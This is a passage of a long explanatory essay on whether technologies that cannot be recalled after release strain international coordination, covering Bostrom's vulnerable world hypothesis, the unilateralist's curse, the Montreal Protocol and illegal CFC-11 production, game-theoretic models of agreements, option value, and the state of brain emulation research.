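# Technologies that cannot be recalled once released, and whether they would strain humanity's ability to coordinate

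## What it means for a technology's release to be irreversible

A technology's release is irreversible if removing the technology from use everywhere, not only at its source, is afterwards impossible or would take more resources than any likely coalition would commit. Release means letting the technology, or the means to make it, pass beyond its developer's sole control. Suppose several actors, such as a few companies, a government and a university group, each become able to produce the same technology, and any one of them can release it irreversibly. If it then does great harm, the world could have avoided that harm only if every actor had held back. When all of them mean well, the one who goes ahead tends to be the most optimistic, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. The question is whether irreversibility makes it harder for humanity to agree on preventing a harm and then keep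 to the agreement.

The usual example is whole brain emulation, software that simulates a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, the emulation would be a file, and anyone who obtained it could copy it without limit and share the copies.

Emulation is an extreme case. In milder ones, "irreversible" can mean at least three things. First, it can mean that nobody can stop production. A government can order a company to stop making something, but it has a much harder time when the makers are anonymous, in a hostile country, or number in the hundreds. Second, it can mean that nobody can remove the copies. Even if the developer stops and deletes everything, other people go on using the copies they already have. Third, it can mean that nobody can undo the effects.

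A technology can be withdrawn while its effects remain. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021, but the lead is still in roadside soil and in the bones of people who grew up breathing it. A technology can also remain in circulation after people have limited the harm it can do. The Conficker worm, a piece of malicious software from 2008, was still turning up on neglected computers years after Microsoft had fixed the flaw that let it in. Nobody recalled the worm, but people made most machines immune to it.

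For the thought experiment, a release is irreversible when nobody can remove the copies, regardless of what has happened to the source or how mild the effects are. Whether people can remove them depends on cost as well as on what is possible. The smallpox virus had spread from person to person for many centuries before governments eradicated it everywhere except a couple of laboratories. The last natural case was in 1977, and the final campaign cost around $300 million. If it had cost a thousand times as much, people would probably now describe smallpox as impossible to eradicate.

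### What blocks recall

Emulations, like other digital files, would be hard to recall because they are easy to copy. In 2007 the body that licensed the copy protection on HD DVDs sent legal demands to websites that had published one of its 32-digit keys. Users responded by posting the key on so many pages that the demands became pointless.

Knowledge can persist even when no file contains it. In John McPhee's book *The Curve of Binding Energy*, the bomb designer Ted Taylor said that a crude nuclear device could be very simple and gave a rough idea of what it would need, but refused to describe the rest. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read this and worked out the design anyway, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Nielsen compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name is enough to summon it.

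Other things cannot be recalled because they reproduce. Sugar researchers released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles in the cane fields, and the toads have since spread across northern Australia. Still other things move out of reach. The radio message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974 is traveling at the speed of light, so nothing sent after it can catch up.

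These obstacles call for different kinds of agreement. Files and know-how persist because people keep them, so laws, prices and shame can affect whether they persist. Those pressures have no effect on toads that have already spread or radio signals that have already been sent. Using know-how to cause damage also tends to require materials. If a material is scarce, governments can treat it as a chokepoint, an input they control to limit use even after the knowledge has spread. Recalling an emulation could involve several of these obstacles at once, since it might copy itself or travel as a signal.

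### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), the best-known statement of the worry, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes largely to luck, and it cannot put a ball back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent."

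If each draw has a chance *p* of being black, independently of the others, then the chance of getting through *n* draws safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 draws and 5% after 3,000. This depends on *p* staying above some positive floor, and nobody knows whether it does.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. It holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization gets far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation need not mean extinction. Bostrom sets the bar at something as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

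- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, above all where countries see their vital security at stake.
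- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act to a large degree from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Which gap in governance matters most depends on the technology. If it lets small groups cause mass destruction, as in Bostrom's story of a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the danger lies in gaps in policing, because among billions of people somebody will want to use it. If it tempts great powers to strike first, or gives many actors a reason to each do a little damage, the danger lies in the lack of global governance. Bostrom also allows for technologies with hidden dangers. Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists had to work out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

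Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen sketches a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to turn up, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen also points out that whether a simple recipe for ruin exists depends on circumstances as well as physics. For example, whether a molecule sets off a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters. Whether a technology can be recalled also depends on circumstances, because good monitoring could make it possible to withdraw things that otherwise could not be withdrawn.

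The urn is a little misleading about release, however, because a technology can be recalled without being un-invented. People have to stop making and using it, but they don't have to forget how to make it. Bostrom does allow for some control, arguing that even if every possible technology will arrive someday, the order of arrival can matter, so it makes sense to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones. Chlorofluorocarbons are a stronger example, since hardly anyone makes them now even though chemists still know how.

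### A technology that governments did recall

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from that light. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had dropped steeply since the 1970s. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, on 16 September 1987. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a notice from the UN's World Meteorological Organization.

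The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required only a freeze on CFCs and then a cut by half. Later revisions required a full phase-out, by 2010 for developing countries. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and further rules restricted exports to them and trade in products that contained the gases. A country that refused to join could not simply take over the business that others were giving up, and its losses grew with each new member. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund helps pay for developing countries to meet their obligations. The Ozone Secretariat reports that a meeting in Kigali in November 2026 settled on $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years.

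CFCs were a good candidate for recall in other ways. Making enough to do significant harm takes chemical plants producing thousands of tonnes, and manufacturers could find substitutes. Because the gas does not copy itself and its harm is very roughly proportional to the amount in the air, 2% of production continuing illegally would do something like 2% of the damage. If a technology spreads by copying, the 2% that survives a recall can grow back to the original amount.

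Somebody did carry on illegally making CFC-11, a gas used to blow insulating foam, after the Protocol's 2010 deadline for ending production. The gas's concentration in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that the decline since 2012 had been 50% slower than expected, although countries were declaring virtually no production. They concluded that someone was making new CFC-11, according to Chemistry World's *Surprise increase in trichlorofluoromethane emissions linked to east Asia*. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s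 Mysterious Rise to East China*.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that global emissions averaged 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 and 69,000 in 2014–2018, then fell to 52,000 in 2019. Each of these levels is uncertain by about 10,000 tonnes, partly because nobody knows exactly how long the gas lasts in the air. The changes are more certain. Emissions rose by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 7,000, then fell by 18,000, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019 alone. By early 2020 the concentration was dropping by about 1% a year, faster than in any year since regular measurements began in the 1970s. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had been rising and falling each autumn in step with other industrial gases, a sign of emissions from eastern Asia, but this pattern disappeared in 2019. Emissions fell before the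 pandemic slowed industry, so an economic slump does not explain the decline.

Enforcement probably explains the decline in CFC-11 emissions. China inspected its factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher controls, and eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the global decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Inspectors found much less production than atmospheric measurements implied, so those measurements are the best evidence that the factories stopped. As of 2021, the sources of the rest of the earlier increase in emissions were still unknown.

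Some of the illicit gas is still around. Most of it probably went into foam, and Montzka and colleagues estimate that the world's stock of CFC-11 in foam grew by between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes, on top of 1.3 to 1.6 million tonnes. That foam will leak for many years. If the cuts hold, they expect the leaks to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine that other gases put into the atmosphere. Governments stopped the production but left the foam in walls and old appliances, so they have to wait for the effects to fade.

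The ozone layer will take a long time to recover. The 2022 scientific assessment, the most recent full one, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies stay in place. The next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of the year. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes this to an unusually powerful polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over the pole, and says that recovery is still on track for later this century.

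One delay in the ozone layer's recovery comes from an exemption in the Montreal Protocol. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% of production would escape. The paper projects that 3.6% will escape over the rest of the century. That could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

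Detecting the CFC-11 violation required a network of air-sampling stations, and that network has gaps, particularly in the Global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties discussed adding stations there at the Kigali meeting but could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries. They also reached no decision on proposals about licensing, data reporting and illegal trade, which they will take up again in 2027.

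## Why an irreversible release is hard to prevent by agreement

When factories went on making CFC-11 in breach of the Montreal Protocol, other countries had time to notice, investigate and watch the emissions fall. An irreversible release can't be corrected after the fact, so an agreement to prevent one has to hold for every actor, every year, for as long as anyone is able to release the technology. That is difficult even if every actor means well, because a single actor who wrongly judges the release to be beneficial can go ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

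### The most optimistic actor decides

Suppose each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by putting sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that the costs outweigh the benefits, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the whole world gets cooler. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

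In their model, *N* actors can each take some step, and each wants to take it only if its true value to the common good, *V*\*, is positive. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each actor sees *V*\* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. If the step is harmful, so that *V*\* is negative, an actor correctly holds back as long as its error is no larger than −*V*\*. The chance that all *N* hold back is *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

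*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ.

If *V*\* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. *F*(1) is about 0.84, so a lone actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58%. The table gives this chance for other numbers of actors and for more harmful steps.

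| Actors able to take the step | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% | 13% |

The curse is weak when a step is so harmful that only a wild misjudgment could make it look good. But harm here is measured relative to how much informed people's estimates differ. A technology that would do enormous damage still belongs in the first column if estimates of it vary widely enough, as they may for something nobody has tried.

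The opposite mistake, in which all five actors wrongly hold back when the true value is +1, happens only about once in 10,000 cases. The group is therefore biased toward acting even though no individual is.

The risk is higher when actors also expect a private benefit. If each of the five would get a private benefit worth half a unit, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step rises from 58% to 84%. Shared errors lower the risk. If all five rely on the same study, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and in the extreme case they behave like a single actor, with a 16% chance of taking the harmful step.

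Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also affects steps that people can undo, but that irreversibility makes it worse. If the other nineteen nations could clear the sulfate from the sky, they would waste money doing so, and some harm might occur before they noticed. The twentieth nation might even release more in response. If they could not clear it, the twentieth nation's decision would stand even if all the others disagreed with it.

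The same arithmetic can also make an agreement harder to reach. If a treaty needs every signature, the most pessimistic party decides whether it comes into force. When five parties judge a treaty whose true value is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them mistakes it for a bad deal and blocks it. In practice, negotiators reduce this risk by talking to each other and changing the terms. But agreements are also easier to leave than to form. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that forming an agreement between sovereign parties takes everyone's consent, while most treaties, including the Paris Agreement on climate change, let any single party withdraw. One withdrawal is a setback for most treaties, but it could be enough to defeat the purpose of an agreement against an irreversible release.

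### Holding the optimist back

The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail if the actors don't know who the others are, if the evidence is dangerous to spread, or if they still disagree after hearing everything.

An actor can also correct for the curse on its own, much as a sensible bidder bids below their own estimate. It should ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic of the group, since that is when its decision makes a difference. Suppose true values and the errors in actors' estimates both follow the standard normal distribution. Then the best policy for two actors is to go ahead only if they estimate the step's value at more than 0.54, and for four actors only if they estimate it at more than 1. With four actors and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0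 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one goes ahead from 50% to 9%. A step worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time. But each actor needs a rough idea of how many others there are, and has to trust them to use the same rule.

The third remedy is for actors to keep their opinions but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person able to take the step decide, cuts the risk with five actors from 58% to 16%. A majority vote would cut it to 3%. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

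All of these remedies are voluntary. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the result, and ask whether it would be fair to let that nation vote. If the project were irreversible, the bigger problem would be that excluding that nation from the vote would not stop it from going ahead.

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse is often a problem. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he argues that societies already have institutions that make up for individual misjudgments. For example, a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if the software also flags possible side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, badly regulated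 areas and new technologies. His drug example depends on later testers being able to stop the drug. Since nobody can stop a technology after an irreversible release, his objection reduces the number of cases where the curse applies but doesn't exclude irreversible releases.

A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes a broader case for people who act alone. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The author argues that people already defer too much, and that where caution is needed, as with weapons, the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably would not have. They concede that unilateral action may have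 done more good than harm overall, but add that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

The post's historical examples are weaker evidence about irreversible releases, because most of its heroes did things that others could reject or reverse. Doctors who disagreed with Semmelweis, for example, could continue not washing their hands. Another hero, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, acted alone by not treating a missile warning as real. One commenter on the post argues that technology is increasingly likely to have irreversible effects worldwide, so the curse deserves more attention over time.

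### Small chances add up

So far each actor has made one decision. In reality an actor that holds back this year can change its mind next year, after an election, a bankruptcy or a change of director. If each of *N* actors has a chance *p* of releasing in any year, the chance that at least one does so within *T* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵀ.

If each of 20 actors has an independent 1% chance of releasing the technology each year, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is about 87%. To keep the ten-year risk below 10%, each actor's yearly chance would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Reducing the number of actors by the same factor would help about as much. At 1% each, even two actors would exceed the 10% limit, with a combined ten-year risk of 18%.

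Now suppose that the others could undo any violation within a year. The same 20 actors, each with the same 1% annual chance of violating the agreement, would leave the world in violation in about 18% of years. That is a bad record, but the agreement would work in the other 82%, and it would be as likely to work in the fiftieth year as in the first. When nobody can undo a violation, the first one is permanent, so a level of compliance that would be respectable for an ordinary treaty is close to useless for one meant to prevent an irreversible release.

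*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilization would survive if many people were able to end it. The chance of disaster reaches 50% after roughly 0.7/(*Np*) years, which is about three and a half years for the 20 actors. The formula treats the actors as identical, but one reckless actor can outweigh thousands of careful ones. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) considers 2,755 entities that each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization. The median time to disaster is 251 years, but it falls to 4.2 years if just one of them has a 15% yearly chance instead.

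The calculation also assumes that the actors are independent and that *p* stays the same, and both assumptions are probably not quite true. Suppose each actor's yearly chance depends on a shared fact, such as how profitable the technology turns out to be, and is equally likely to be 2% for everyone or zero for everyone. The average is still 1%, but the ten-year risk drops from 87% to 49%.

Learning can matter even more. If growing evidence of danger halved each actor's chance of releasing the technology every year, the ten-year risk would be 33% and would barely rise after that. So, as with Bostrom's urn, disaster is certain in the long run only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink fast enough. That chance could also grow, since technologies tend to get cheaper and more people learn to make them.

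### What repeated dealings can no longer repair

Countries often keep agreements without a world government to enforce them, and the standard explanation is that they expect to deal with each other again. Game theorists illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries choose each year whether to keep or break an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1. In a single year, a country gets more by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, yet both get more if they both keep it than if they both break it.

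Holding back can become the better choice if the two countries face the same decision every year. Let the discount factor *δ* be how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that the two countries will still be dealing with each other next year, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains. Suppose each country holds back until the other breaks the agreement, and then never holds back again. Holding back forever brings 3 a year, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*). Breaking the agreement brings 5 once and 1 a year from then on, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good when *δ* is 0.5 or more. If *δ* is 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and breaking the agreement is worth 14.

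That rule is a strong deterrent, but a single mistake, such as a misread order or a laboratory leak, ends cooperation for good. More forgiving rules avoid this. "Tit for tat" cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move, so it resumes cooperation as soon as the other side does. It won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, and Axelrod thought forgiveness was one reason. It has done less well since, finishing fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament that closely copied Axelrod's.

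Some forgiveness also works well in experiments with people. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play the repeated game while chance sometimes changed their intended moves. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first offense, and many tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. Camerer and colleagues replicated the study in 2016, according to the entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's database of replications.

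Forgiveness achieves much less after an irreversible release, because forgiving the country responsible can't recall the technology or restore the agreement under which everybody got 3 a year. With *δ* = 0.9 again, suppose one country breaks the agreement by accident. If it can recall the technology within a year, the other country loses 3, the payoff it would have had that year. If it can't, and both countries get 1 a year from then on, the other country loses the equivalent of 21. An accidental release does as much damage as a deliberate one.

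If an actor deliberately violates the agreement, however, and will suffer the permanent harm too, it gets 5 once and then 1 a year, the same as under the harshest punishment in the repeated game. It therefore has the same incentive to comply, even if it doubts that anyone would punish it. Irreversibility adds no temptation for an actor that is patient, careful and sure of the harm.

This protection disappears if the releaser expects to escape the harm. Suppose the releaser would keep getting 3 a year while everyone else got 1. Releasing would then be worth 32 to it, compared with 30 for holding back. Other countries could threaten sanctions, but they would have less reason to carry out the threat than under an ordinary treaty. Sanctions are costly, they would not bring the technology back, and a first release can happen only once, so there would be no repeat to deter. The main remaining reason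 to impose them would be to protect other agreements.

### Releasing first because somebody will

An actor that would rather nobody released a technology may still want to release it first if it thinks somebody will. The centipede game is a simple version of this problem. In one form, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a pile, and the game ends as soon as anybody takes two. With five bills, players who always take one end up with $3 and $2. But the second player would do better by taking two on the fourth move, so the first player should take two on the third, and so on back to the start. By this reasoning, the first player takes $2 immediately and the other gets nothing. Real players rarely behave this way, so the incentive to act first does not always determine what people do.

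Prisoner's dilemma payoffs illustrate how strong the pressure to release can be. Suppose an actor can either release now, getting 5 this year and 1 a year afterward, or wait, getting 3 a year until somebody else releases. If somebody else does, it gets 0 that year and 1 a year afterward. With a discount factor of 0.9, releasing now is worth 14. Waiting is worth 30 if nobody else will ever release, but only about 19 if there is a 10% chance each year that somebody will. If that chance is above about 24%, releasing now is worth more than waiting.

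With 20 actors, the other 19 together reach that level if each has only about a 1.5% chance of releasing in a given year. At 1% each, waiting is still slightly better than releasing, at 15.8 against 14. A small loss of trust could therefore start a race. If everyone thinks the others are a little more likely to release, releasing becomes the better choice for everyone, which makes their fears correct. Members of an agreement therefore need to trust each other as well as comply.

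*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes hard-to-reverse actions, such as a commander burning the army's boats, as perhaps the most common way for one party to commit itself without anyone else's consent. An actor could exploit this by releasing a technology and leaving everyone else to adapt. But it could also publicly destroy its own equipment or stocks, which would give others less reason to fear that it will release the technology first, as long as what it destroys is hard to replace.

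### Why a careful decision-maker would wait

Irreversibility also gives each actor a reason for caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, showed that delaying an irreversible step can be worthwhile even for someone who does not particularly dislike risk. They studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but development cannot be undone. Option value is what the owner gains by keeping the choice open until more is known.

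Suppose a technology that nobody could recall has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is good or bad, and that a benefit next year is worth 0.95 times as much as one today. The decision-maker would then release it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55. If people could recall a bad technology with a total loss of 1, releasing it now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9, slightly more than waiting.

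Ignoring the discount, option value is the average result of choosing after learning the truth (9 in the example) minus the average result of the best choice made beforehand (4). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this difference can never be negative. Intuitively, someone who has learned more can always do what they would have done anyway.

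Waiting also has downsides, which the 5% discount in the example represents. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time doesn't run backward, including the loss of benefits during a delay. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that waiting can also mean missing an opportunity altogether. Not every model favors delay. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, irreversibility calls for more caution in a wide range of cases, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

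There is little evidence about how large option value is in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

In the example, though, a careful decision-maker has to be much surer that a release is safe if it can't be recalled. Releasing now is the better choice if the chance of harm is below about one in three when recall is possible, or below about one in 100 when it isn't.

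This caution also weakens the case for releasing first, because an actor that cares only about the common good gains nothing by rushing. If it waits and nobody else releases the technology, it gets 8.55. If somebody else does, the world is no worse off than if the actor had released it. A race requires actors who want something for themselves or think their own version would be safer than a rival's.

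But waiting preserves the choice only if everyone waits. If one of the 20 actors puts the chance of harm at 0.5% while the rest put it at 10%, that actor will sensibly release at once and end the wait for all of them. Even if irreversibility made everyone so careful that each actor's yearly chance of releasing the technology fell from 1% to 0.25%, there would still be a 39% chance that at least one of them would release it within ten years, and that release would be permanent.

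### Whether a clear line helps

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested in the laboratory how well groups avoid a shared disaster. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play one of four versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

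In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips, and each member would lose €15 if the group fell short. In the second version, the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. In the third, the number of chips needed was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200, and in the fourth, both were uncertain. A computerized spinning wheel determined the unknown amounts after everyone had bought their chips.

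When the students knew how many chips they needed, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the loss, and not knowing the size of the loss did not hurt their results. None of the 20 groups avoided it when they did not know the number of chips needed. Sixteen bought so few that the loss was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of it, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. Students who did not know the number proposed higher targets on average than those who did, but their groups bought only about 80 chips, roughly half as many. More than three-quarters of these students bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

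The collapse happens because the unknown target turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the target is known to be 150 and the others are buying 135, a student can buy the last 15 chips for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the usual €0.05 return, which is less than the €1 an expensive chip costs. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, so they should all buy more, but none of them has a selfish reason to.

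In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups can cooperate to avoid crossing a threshold when its location is slightly uncertain, but fail once the uncertainty passes a certain point. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of such experiments, reports that people still cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

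An agreement against an irreversible release resembles the easier version of the game in that everyone knows how many releases are too many, which gives some reason for optimism. But the students also knew that missing the target would hurt, whereas people deciding about a new technology may doubt that it is harmful. It can also be unclear what counts as a release. A developer might publish part of a method, share it with a partner or sell a restricted version, and nobody may know which of these steps will put the technology beyond control.

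In each of the two groups that failed with a known target, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Those two students were 1% of the 200, and they caused 10% of the groups to fail. The repeated-chances formula gives almost the same failure rate for groups of ten people who each have a 1% chance of defecting.

### Finding out too late

Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. If the decision-maker in the earlier example would learn nothing in another year, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, less than the 4 from releasing immediately. The OECD chapter makes the general point that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty.

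David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is still easy to control, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the leaded gasoline. Now the problems are obvious, but whole cities depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become visible only after people use a technology on a large scale.

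The second half of the dilemma is worse for an irreversible release, because controlling who has the technology is no longer practical once it is out. The dilemma also makes agreement harder. Governments acted on CFCs after scientists had found damage to the ozone layer, but an agreement to prevent an irreversible release has to come before there is any damage to find. Opinions about the harm are likely to vary most at that stage, so the unilateralist's curse is also strongest then.

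Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and fix cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this takes foresight too. The ability to correct mistakes costs money, and someone who can predict nothing about a technology can't tell how much of that ability is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy thinks that Collingridge overstated how ignorant people are about a technology's future, and that they can make somewhat reliable predictions about most technologies.

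How well people can predict the effects of a release depends partly on whether they can test the technology without releasing it. Tests in a sealed laboratory can show whether a microbe infects human cells, but not what it would do in forests and oceans. Developers who keep a program on their own computers can watch how it behaves and switch it off, but they learn less about what the public would do with it.

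## Whether a released brain emulation could be recalled

Even if brain emulations were easy to copy, a copy would be useful only to someone with a machine that could run it, and a human emulation would need an enormous one. A human emulation might also be a person, so deleting it could amount to killing. How much these points would affect recall depends on how emulation would work, which nobody fully knows yet.

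### From a brain to a program

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published the first detailed plan for emulation in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) updates it and keeps its distinction between simulating a brain and emulating one. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation of the writer would either have the memory or lack it.

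Researchers would start by recording activity in living brains, either with implanted electrodes or by engineering neurons to glow when active and filming them through a microscope. They would later need these recordings of how neurons behave to set up a model and check it.

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and people correct the mistakes. Correcting the tracing of a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Newer methods are much faster. One uses an absorbent polymer to swell the tissue to about twenty times its size, which makes the connections visible under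 ordinary light microscopes. Google's tracing software, PATHFINDER, cuts the correction work by a factor of about 80.

Next, programmers turn the map into a working model, in which equations convert each neuron's inputs into outputs. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells, as Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Researchers have to measure these missing values, guess them or adjust them until the model matches the recordings.

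An emulation also needs the rules by which a brain changes. As a person learns, connections form, strengthen, weaken and disappear over periods from a fraction of a second to weeks, through chemistry that scientists only partly understand. Without these rules, an emulation might behave normally for a minute or so but could not form lasting memories. If the rules were slightly wrong, it might gradually come to resemble the original person as they would be after years on a mind-altering drug.

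### What exists in late 2026

No one has fully emulated any animal, not even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Scientists published its wiring in 1986, but the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons at once, partly because a crawling worm swings its head too fast for the software to track.

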